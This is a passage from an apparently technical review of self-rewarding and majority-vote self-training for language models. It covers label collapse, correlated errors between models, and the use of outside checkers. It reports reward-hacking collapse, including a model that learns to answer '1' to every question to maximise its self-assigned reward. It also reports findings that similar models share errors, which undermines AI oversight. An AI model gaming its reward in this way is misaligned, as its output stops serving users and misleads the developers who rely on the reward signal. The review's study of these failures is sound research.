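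CREAM trains less firmly when pairs appear to be near-ties, whereas temporal self-rewarding is designed to avoid producing them. A pair with a large gap in quality should be easier to label correctly, but the experiments measured neither label accuracy nor agreement between versions, and they did not include CREAM as a baseline. The current version still does all the scoring, so the method can't detect an error in that version's judgment. When a 13-billion-parameter external judge did the scoring instead, both the temporal method and plain self-rewarding improved significantly.

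Other work uses consistency in self-training without comparing successive versions in this way. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) concerns consistency between different ways one version can judge an answer. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses consistency to train a model that judges other models' answers.

### An outside test of CREAM

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, ran CREAM and plain self-rewarding on newer models. Their replication was inexact because a prompted judge gave each answer a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score based on log-probabilities. They measured answer quality with GPT-5 and recorded how often the model's own verdicts matched GPT-5's.

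| Model and task | Start | Plain self-rewarding, three rounds | CREAM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety questions | 88.6% | 45.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 62.4% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

CREAM reduced the collapse of the Llama model but did not prevent it. The model's verdicts matched GPT-5's on 71.8% of answers at the start and on 56.3% after three rounds of CREAM. The Qwen model, which began with a match rate of 89.4%, improved about equally with either method. In these two cases, consistency regularisation limited the damage from poor labels but added almost nothing when the labels were good.

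Another experiment, with plain self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B, helps explain how stability can be useful without indicating correctness. Zhu and colleagues deliberately reversed some correct verdicts, which lowered the initial match rate from 84.8% to 72.1%. Answer quality fell by another 12.8 points in the two rounds after the first update when the judge changed along with the model, but by only 0.1 points when they kept the original judge throughout.

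A frozen judge is the extreme case of agreement between versions, because it is identical in every round. In a run without reversed verdicts, its match rate with GPT-5 stayed at 84.8%. Freezing the judge stopped its errors from multiplying, but it was still wrong about roughly 15% of new answers in each round. CREAM's smoothing may work partly in the same way, because a model that trains less firmly on its own preferences also changes more slowly as a judge.

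Zhu and colleagues could distinguish a stable judge from an accurate one because they had verdicts from outside the loop, and they found that a small number of them was enough. In the run without reversed verdicts, the third version had a match rate of 91.1% over the full evaluation. Samples of 128 outside verdicts gave an average estimate of 90.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

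## Records of training runs in which wrong answers became stable

Researchers can check every label in a self-training run by using mathematics problems with known answers. They hide the answers during training, record the labels the model gives itself, and score those labels afterwards. Many of these records come from test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. Each step follows the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, which rewards the solutions that reach the most common final answer. The model returns to the same questions many times, so the records contain a series of labels for each question from successive states of the model.

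### Problems the model used to solve

Lin and colleagues recorded training runs for three small models on four sets of competition problems, choosing each label by a vote among 64 sampled answers. For each problem, they compared the share of correct sampled answers early in training (averaged over the first three checkpoints) with the share at the end (averaged over the last five). A problem counts as degraded if the share starts at 50% or more and falls by more than 20 percentage points. It counts as learned if the share starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more, and as reliably right if the share starts at 70% or more and ends at 60% or more.

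| Outcome on MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably right | 2.8% | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Degraded | 53.8% | 13.8% | 0.8% |
| Learned | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Out of 500 problems, the Llama model got worse on 269, learned one, and was wrong throughout on another 182. Training did little damage to Qwen3-4B because it was reliably right on 372 of the problems at the start, so the votes mostly reinforced right answers.

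These definitions make degradation easier to record than learning. A fall from 60% to 30% counts as degraded, but a rise from 40% to 100% does not count as learned. But this barely affects the Llama result, because the category that would contain such rises holds only about 0.4% of the problems.

The Llama figures are harder to reconcile with the model's overall score. The degraded problems lost 63 points on average, while the problems that were always wrong did not change. Even if every problem ended as high as its category allows, the final average would be only about 31%. Yet Lin and colleagues report that the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They explain that gains on solvable problems mask the losses on others, but only 2.8% of problems were reliably right, too few for their gains to offset losses this large. The reported score may come from an earlier checkpoint or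 different sampling settings. The contrast between the weak and strong models is probably sound, but the exact share of degraded problems is less certain.

### Before and after the labels settle

Lin and colleagues track the flip rate and the match rate, both of which can be measured without knowing the true answers. The match rate here is the share of samples that give the majority answer. Early in training, the majority may alternate between the right answer and a plausible wrong one, and the flip rate is high. Eventually one answer dominates, the match rate rises, and the flip rate falls sharply.

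For the Llama model on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the labels were still flipping and 3.3% after they stopped. These figures appear to cover only the problems that ended up degraded or always wrong. On those problems, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third.

Final accuracy has to be low when the analysis includes only problems that ended badly, so the 3.3% is not the precision of stable labels in general. Most of Qwen3-4B's labels on the same benchmark settled on right answers. The 41.1% is more informative because it shows that the model was still producing many right answers to these problems before training suppressed them.

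A low flip rate alone does not show that the labels are correct, because labels also stop flipping when a wrong answer wins. Wang and colleagues, who study majority-vote errors, therefore try only to limit the damage from chance variation in the votes. They train more cautiously on problems where the samples disagree, and their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

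### Why agreement makes a wrong label more harmful

Some rewards can still be right when the label is wrong. Suppose a model samples ten answers to a problem whose true answer is 12. Four of the answers are 15, one is 12, and the other five are five different wrong answers. The label is the most common answer, 15, so the four answers of 15 wrongly get a reward and the correct answer wrongly gets none. The other five correctly get no reward, so half of the rewards are right.

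Now suppose that nine samples say 15 and one says 12. The label is the same as before, but all ten rewards are wrong. For a wrong label, the share of correct rewards is

reward accuracy = 1 − share giving the majority answer − share giving the right answer

As the model settles on a wrong answer, fewer samples give other wrong answers, so fewer rewards are correct by accident. A developer who sees the samples converge may trust the label more, even though the rewards based on it have become less accurate.

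### Trying to tell harmless settling from harmful settling

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to intervene before wrong answers become dominant. It permanently flags a problem if its label has changed in at least two of the last five steps. They reason that a label with no rival answers is probably a right answer becoming more certain, while one that replaced other answers may be a wrong answer that displaced the right one. Once a flagged problem's average match rate exceeds 50%, the method skips 70% of its updates, up to a limit of a quarter of all problems per step.

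The flag marks problems whose label changed, whether or not the new label is correct. A correct answer that starts with 45% of the votes and overtakes a wrong one will trigger it, but a wrong answer that starts with 90% and keeps its majority will not. The method partly allows for this by briefly cutting rewards by 15% on unflagged problems with a high match rate, since these may be stuck on a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues do not report how many flagged and unflagged labels were wrong, which would test the idea directly.

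The method also reduces rewards while labels are flipping, by multiplying them by

weight = 1 − 0.5 × flip rate

At a flip rate of 0.4, the reward falls to 80% of its normal size, or to 56% if more than 60% of the current samples agree. When flipping stops, the reward returns to its full size. This seems backwards, because right answers were common during the flipping and rare afterwards. According to the paper's abstract, the weight falls when the flip rate declines, which is the opposite of what the formula does.

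Reducing rewards early can still help because, while two answers compete, a few chance votes can put the wrong one ahead, and smaller rewards slow the model's shift toward it. TTRL-Guard also gives a small reward to any losing answer that appears in at least 8 of 32 samples, which helps a correct answer survive longer. After the labels settle, the method relies on skipping updates to limit further damage.

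| Average score on the four benchmarks | Before training | Majority-vote training | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

On MATH-500, the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse, including milder cases, fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The share on which it stayed reliably right rose from 2.8% to 32.0%, while the share it learned to solve rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The method therefore mainly preserved answers the model could already find. Its largest relative gain, from 15.6% to 24.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 AIME, amounts to two or three of the competition's 30 problems.

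Lin and colleagues take the order of events as evidence that controlling the flips causes the gain. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, runs with TTRL-Guard suppressed the flips earlier and finished at 53.8% instead of 52.4%. That difference is about one problem, and the method changes several parts of training at once. Still, the result shows that an early fall in the flip rate can accompany a better outcome, so the fall is not a reliable warning sign on its own.

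The method works best when the model initially answers 30% to 70% of the problems correctly. Its settings may need tuning for each dataset. Lin and colleagues compared settings by accuracy, which a developer could not measure without true answers.

### A model that gave every question the same answer

Majority-vote training can also fail on all questions at once. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. With two of the training sets, of 12,000 and 919 problems, training on majority-vote labels roughly doubled the starting model's score and reached about the same peak as training on true answers.

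The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Scores at first rose as fast as in the run with true answers, but they peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of that run's final level and then collapsed. The run with true answers kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every question with incoherent text followed by the answer "1".

Answering "1" to every question is an optimal strategy under the training objective. If all 32 samples are "1", the majority answer is "1" and every sample receives the full reward. The labels also stop changing, so successive versions agree perfectly. As scores fell, the self-assigned reward rose suddenly and the model's output moved sharply away from that of the original model. A developer could see these signs, and the repeated "1", without knowing the correct answers. It would be harder to notice a model whose stable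 wrong answers varied from question to question.

Shafayat and colleagues then removed the feedback between the model and its labels by taking the original model's vote once on every problem and using the results as fixed labels for the whole run. Training remained stable and reached a score comparable to the peak with changing labels.

Because the labels in this run were frozen, the flip rate was zero from the first step and every wrong label stayed wrong. Stable wrong labels are therefore not enough to cause this kind of collapse. Answering "1" to everything earns a reward on every problem when the labels follow the model, but only on problems whose stored label is 1 when the labels are fixed. Freezing the labels protected the run much as freezing the judge did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but it did not make the labels more accurate.

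Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *RESTRAIN* with another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 14,000 of the DAPO problems. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.0% |
| Current majority vote | 42.2% |
| Current majority vote, easy problems only | 42.8% |
| Fixed majority vote from the starting model | 43.1% |
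| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| True answers | 51.4% |

Fixed labels prevented a collapse and gave about five points of improvement, compared with more than thirteen from true answers.

RESTRAIN came close to the result with true answers by using the degree of agreement among samples to weight every sampled answer as a possible label, instead of choosing one. More common answers get more weight, but if no answer appears at least three times in 16 samples, the method treats them all as wrong. It also gives less weight to problems on which the starting model's samples disagreed. When Yu and colleagues trained on the majority answer alone, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the starting model.

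The weights based on the starting model also had to stay fixed. When Yu and colleagues let them change with the model, training collapsed after about 100 steps.

### The same rise and fall with other rewards

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares majority voting with four other ways to reward a model for agreeing with itself, all based on the model's confidence in the words it generates. The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO. Accuracy generally rose and then fell across rewards and settings. But the most cautious settings delayed the fall to around 1,000 steps, and one confidence reward changed accuracy very little.

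Training failed differently under each reward. With majority voting, performance degraded gradually. Rewarding the total probability of a response favoured very short responses, because every added word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty favoured repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

The number of samples per vote also affected whether majority-vote training collapsed. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for the full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Using more samples identifies the model's preferred answer more reliably, but it also reinforces that answer more consistently, even when it is wrong.

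The same study trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards, to see what happens to individual answers. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong, much as in the five-vote toy model. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Small datasets and wrong initial answers

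Collapse depended strongly on the number of training problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports runs of 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. The model reached agreement without collapsing when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. The outcomes for 32 problems and for 512 problems were each the same across all three random seeds.

The proposed explanation is that a model trained on only a few problems can memorise an answer to each one without changing how it approaches mathematics in general. After 600 steps, the outputs of the model trained on 32 problems differed from the original model's about half as much as those of the model trained on 512, by a standard measure. Shafayat and colleagues likewise found no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem,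 and training then largely stopped because all the samples earned the same reward.

The same study's extreme test used 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. On each problem, more than 40% of 64 samples from the original model had the same wrong answer. During training, one or two labels were right at a few early steps, but after 100 steps none were. Agreement among the samples continued to rise. Scores on two other sets of competition problems still improved slightly.

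In this run, training was stable and the model improved on other problems, yet agreed-label precision on the training problems was zero. A related experiment suggests how a model can improve despite wrong labels. The researchers trained the model on six problems, one at a time, with rewards that mostly favoured wrong answers. In each case, its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. Greater certainty can help on a new problem if the model already leans towards the right answer, even if the same training entrenches a mistake elsewhere.

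Training on easy problems is another way to protect against collapse. Shafayat and colleagues selected the third of DAPO on which the original model's samples agreed most, a method that requires no true answers. Three passes through this subset caused no collapse, and the score reached about the same level as training on true answers for the whole set. A subset chosen by the model's actual success rate gave similar results. On this second subset, the self-assigned reward quickly approached its maximum and levelled off at about 0.9, so the model had little left to gain from greater agreement. Collapse might still occur in a longer run.

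### Majority size and accuracy

The success of the easy subset suggests that the size of a majority helps predict whether its answer is right. Yu and colleagues tested this by drawing 64 answers to each DAPO problem from two untrained models and grouping the problems by the number of votes for the most common answer. In both models, larger majorities were right more often, and accuracy dropped sharply when the majority was small. For many problems with small majorities, at least one of the 64 answers was right even though the majority was wrong.

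After 510 steps of training with two of RESTRAIN's three components, the probability that the majority answer was right still fell almost linearly as the majority shrank. So even after substantial training, majority size can indicate which labels are more likely to be right, at least in a run that has not collapsed.

Labels backed by the same size of majority can differ in accuracy at different stages of training. In Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed run, nearly every majority was close to unanimous, but the agreed answer, "1", was right only on problems whose solution was 1. A developer who measured the accuracy of near-unanimous labels at the start of training and assumed it still held at the end would have greatly overestimated it.

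A less extreme example is OctoThinker-8B, a mathematics model that Yu and colleagues trained on majority-vote labels. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a single sampled answer rose from 29.8% to 56.5%, while the accuracy of the majority answer rose only from 64.4% to 67.4%. Most of the improvement came from the model more often giving answers that already won the vote. Agreement must have increased far more than label accuracy, so a majority of a given size was probably weaker evidence of correctness after training.

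### Short mathematical answers and larger judgments

The main strength of these records is exact scoring, which lets researchers follow one label through an entire run and see whether it settled on the right answer without relying on another model to judge it. But the records cover a narrow range of models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and the evidence on how size affects stability is mixed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that Qwen3-1.7B remained stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, but the longest-lasting model in another comparison was Qwen3-8B, which collapsed after 383 steps, compared with 34 for the similarly sized OLMo-2-7B. Initial ability on the problems seems to matter more than size.

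Many of the favourable results also come from Qwen models, which may have encountered some of the benchmark problems before these experiments. If so, their initial majority answers would be correct unusually often, and settling on an answer would look safer than it is on new problems.

The number of steps before collapse may indicate how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse generally gained more from later training on true answers. The study presents this as an indicator that needs no true labels, but it defines collapse as reward accuracy falling below 1%, which can't be calculated without the true answers. A developer without them would need another sign of collapse, such as a sudden rise in agreement.

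Mathematics also suits majority voting because wrong answers can differ from one another. In a task with only two options, such as judging which of two replies is better, reward accuracy is zero whenever the label is wrong, even if the vote was almost evenly split.

Collapse may also be harder to notice in such tasks. A mathematics model that answers "1" to every question is obviously broken, but a judge that always picks the longer reply would still give varied labels, because the longer reply is sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Its labels would be stable from one version to the next, and many would be right, since longer replies are sometimes better.

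## Experiments with a checker from outside the model's own line

If successive versions of a model agree on wrong labels because the later version learned them from the earlier one, a checker that never trained on those labels should catch more of the errors. How much it helps depends on its accuracy and on how many of the model's errors it shares. Many experiments change both at once, which makes it harder to tell which one affected the results.

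### Errors that one model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that resampling does not reveal. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then drew 15 more answers at random. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any of them differed.

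The experiments covered nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' errors, and a majority vote cannot correct them.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern in two OpenAI models from 2025. Each model answered GPQA questions 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of questions, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did so on 62%. Yet GPT-4.1's majority answers were slightly less accurate overall, and 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 36% for GPT-4.1-mini. Part of this agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions,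 GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56%.

Standard error detectors also do worse on repeated errors. The table shows Tan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
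|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Variation among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Variation among samples does worse than guessing because repeated errors show no variation, while some right answers vary. The probe is a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so it needs some true labels. For the last row, a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, takes the first model's answer as input, and another probe uses the second model's activations. Qwen2.5-14B is both larger than the first model and from a different family, so either difference could explain the improvement.

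A smaller test separates the two. The model under test was Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Changing the second model's family while keeping its size similar raised the combined score by about 0.01, while changing from a small to a large model within a family raised it by about 0.03. The small Llama model helped even though its probe was slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's, so the second model doesn't have to be the better detector to be useful. These results cover one model on one dataset, but they suggest that much of the benefit in the larger experiment came from the second model's ability.

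### How often different models make the same mistake

Tan and colleagues used a second model because repeated errors seemed to be specific to each model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. However, the Llama model is much larger, so the overlap may be low because it answered more of the questions correctly.

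*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, which uses four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Matching errors were less common with more options, but the drop was proportionally much smaller than chance would predict.

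The 60% and 9.6% figures are compatible. Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it does not measure how often a second model would fail to catch an error. If a second model errs on 16% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats 9.6% of the first model's errors.

They used regression to examine which pairs of models match most often. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Choosing a checker from another company may therefore reduce matches only slightly if both models are strong.

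Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that similarity grows with capability. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the agreement that accurate models would reach by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA is 0 when two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they agree completely. Two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90%, CAPA is about 0.71. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and CAPA rose strongly with accuracy.

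Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend toward more similar mistakes in stronger models. These models may fail mainly on questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, where their answers would match anyway, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

Models that judge other models' answers also tend to favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Across nine judges, the link between similarity and a favourable score remained after controlling for accuracy.

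### Current models

The pattern continues in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each judge was 91–93% accurate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same pairs. The correlation was about as high between frontier models from different providers (0.42 on average) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

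Hossain and colleagues then adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation between frontier judges hardly changed. But they measured difficulty by how often smaller models failed, so the adjustment could miss pairs that are hard only for strong models.

Common ancestry still makes small models' errors more correlated. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model, differing only in the random choices made during training, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different small models averaged 0.24. Successive versions of one model are even more closely related than those two judges.

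Quite different tasks give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Even a different kind of automated judge, such as a decision model, may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors.

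### Lower overlap and higher accuracy

The least related checker may be too inaccurate to be the best one. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were right on 66% of pairs. The table shows what would happen if a developer kept only the labels on which two judges agree.

| Two judges | First judge's errors that the second shares | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right |
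|---|---|---|---|
| Both 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 60% | 94% | 95% |
| 92% and 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 45% | 65% | 94% |
| Both 92% accurate, independent errors | 8% | 85% | 99% |

The small judge shares 45% of the frontier judge's errors mainly because it is wrong so often. Using it would discard about a third of the pairs and leave labels no cleaner than those from two closely correlated frontier judges. Both real combinations improve only modestly on the 92% accuracy of a single frontier judge. A checker as accurate as the first judge in the second row but with independent errors would be far more useful, but none of the models tested came close.

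Votes among larger groups show the same trade-off. On RewardBench, a majority vote of the three frontier judges was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of six frontier and five small judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety judgments, the mixed group did better, scoring 71.3% against the frontier judges' 68.0%. The frontier judges had little advantage in accuracy there, so it helped more that the small judges made different errors. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

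Training experiments suggest that a labeller's accuracy and its difference from the student both matter. Goel and colleagues used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, already trained on a task, to label data for students of 7 to 9 billion. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their labellers' 79.2%. Students gained more on tasks where they and their labellers made different errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy, so the labeller's greater accuracy accounted for part of the relationship but not all of it.

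A developer also can't tell from two models' names how much their errors overlap. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing the large Qwen judge's decisions gave the largest gain, 10 points, in the arrangement whose errors were least like that judge's, and the smallest, 3 points, in the arrangement whose errors were most like them. The study compared only six arrangements, but its results suggest choosing a checker by measured error overlap.

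### Two judgments inside one model

Some methods get a second opinion from the same model rather than a different one. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares the preference a model states when asked which of two answers is better with the preference implied by its probabilities, measured against a reference model much as in CREAM.

In ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, the two preferences conflicted on about half of all pairs in every round, as often as two coin flips would. The spoken verdicts were only about 50% accurate on RewardBench, so they were close to useless as labels. A developer could have noticed the problem from the disagreement alone.

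The proposed method, SCIR, trains the two judgments to match. When one is more than 70% confident, the other learns to imitate it. The model learns from a preference pair only if both judgments favour the same answer. Agreement rose to a high level and kept rising over the three rounds, but the training partly rewarded agreement itself. RewardBench provides stronger evidence because its labels played no part in the training. There, the preferences on which the two judgments matched were more accurate than either judgment alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of matching preferences increased with each round of SCIR but gradually fell under ordinary self-rewarding.

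SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it almost unchanged at 10.7%, and an external reward model raised it from 10.2% to 15.9%. In the last round, leaving out either the imitation training or the selection of matching pairs lowered the win rate by two to three points. SCIR also used several judging prompts and a penalty on length, so matching was not the only source of improvement.

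This result is the most favourable one for agreement as a guide to correct preference labels. However, it concerns two ways of judging within one version, rather than the same judgment repeated by successive versions. The two judgments share parameters, so a misconception that affects both would still pass the filter.

### Training several models on one another's answers

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B together. The models answer a problem in turn, each reading the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. For every other model, the method measures how much its own answer helps it predict the reference:

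score = log(probability of the reference after reading its own answer) − log(probability of the reference from the problem alone)

Each model then trains on its own answer, with a weight that falls as the score rises. The weight is 0.27 if the answer makes the reference about 20 times more likely, and 0.73 if it makes the reference 20 times less likely. The model that wrote the reference trains on it at full weight. The order changes in each of five passes through the data.

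The training step makes a model's own answer more likely, so the weighting most strongly reinforces the answers that least fit the group's, although Feng and colleagues describe it as correcting those answers. The method may work for another reason, such as the models learning from answers they wrote after seeing their peers' attempts.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models. SimulEq contains simultaneous equations and MultiArith contains arithmetic word problems.

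| Training | SimulEq | MATH-500 (numeric answers) | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 26.0% | 64.5% |
| Each model's own answers | 15.3% | 26.6% | 64.7% |
| Majority-vote labels | 15.6% | 26.2% | 65.6% |
| Peer-predictive training | 18.6% | 28.1% | 68.8% |

The gains of two to four points are consistent and larger than those from a model's own answers or from majority-vote labels. The models were trained and tested on the same problems, without seeing the true answers, so the results do not show how well the gains carry over to new problems. The experiment also did not measure how often the reference was right.

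Agreement across these models by itself would have been a poor source of labels. Before training, a majority vote among the three got 72.9% of MultiArith problems right, while Qwen alone got 85.8%. The vote was also worse than Qwen alone on the other two sets, because the weaker models outvoted Qwen too often.

### Labels from a reworded question or a slower copy

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's labels depend less on its current answers. In the first version of the method, an outside model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each question without changing its meaning. The model in training answers both wordings, and the majority answer to one becomes the label for the other. A wrong answer that depends on the wording will earn less reward, but a mistake in the underlying mathematics can appear under both wordings.

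The second version takes the labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. At each step, the copy's parameters move 1% of the way towards those of the model in training early in the run, and 0.01% of the way near the end. Over 100 steps, the copy's original values lose about 63% of their weight at the first rate and about 1% at the second. The copy therefore improves along with the model, but the model can't quickly change its own labels to earn more reward.

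The table shows scores on MATH-500 after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.4% | 39.2% |
| Current majority vote | 78.6% | 42.8% |
| Reworded question | 78.4% | 46.0% |
| Fixed copy of the starting model | 78.0% | 45.0% |
| Slowly changing copy | 80.6% | 49.8% |
| Reworded question and slow copy | 81.6% | 48.6% |
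| True answers | 86.6% | 49.4% |

Rewording prevented collapse on an easier training set, but not on DAPO. The slow copy remained stable on both. Zhang and colleagues also checked the labels against the true answers during training. Their accuracy rose steadily with the slow copy and stayed nearly flat with the fixed one. With current majority votes, it rose briefly, then fell almost to zero.

Every label here comes from the model's own line, although the name suggests several models rewarding one another. The slow copy shares the model's ancestry and most of its errors, and on Qwen3-8B-Base the best version still scored five points lower than training on true answers. The method's success shows that slowing the feedback can improve labels without an independent checker. But agreement between adjacent copies is high by design, as in Takahashi's many-round training.

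### The cost of an outside checker

The main practical objection to outside checkers is that labelling every item with a large model can cost more than the training itself. A slow copy avoids this expense because many reinforcement learning setups already keep a second copy of the model. Tan and colleagues' method also takes fairly little compute, since the second model reads each answer but does not write its own, and even a 3-billion-parameter model improved detection.

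A developer can also have an outside model check only a sample of the labels. Zhu and colleagues' 128 verdicts from GPT-5 were enough to estimate how often a self-rewarding model's judgments matched GPT-5's. Checking a sample shows whether the labels as a whole are getting worse, at a small fraction of the cost of checking them all, but it doesn't identify the wrong ones, and it misses any errors that the two models share.

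Measuring those shared errors requires true labels, and more of them as models improve. If a model is wrong on 8% of items, 100 items with known answers will contain only about eight of its errors, too few to estimate what share a checker also makes. 500 items would contain about 40, enough to estimate an overlap of 60% to within roughly 15 percentage points.

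## Tests against human judgments

For open-ended tasks without an answer key, researchers compare a model's labels with people's. *ConsistRM* provides the most direct such measurement from inside a self-training loop. It trains a reward model, here a language model that reads two replies, writes a critique and names the better one. The model's past labels help to choose the new label, whereas CREAM uses the previous version of the model only to decide how strongly to train.

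### Adding past labels to the current vote

The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Each time a pair comes up in training, the model judges it eight times. With +1 for a vote or label in favour of reply A and −1 for reply B, the rule is

label = sign of (average of the eight current votes + average of the pair's past labels)

If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label and no reward. The rule does not use the human preferences, so the researchers could use them to score the labels.

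| Training step | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80.25% | 83.45% | 87.31% | 88.25% | 91.50% |

In some of the mathematics runs, the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell almost to zero, but here a model's own labels improved when it trained on them.

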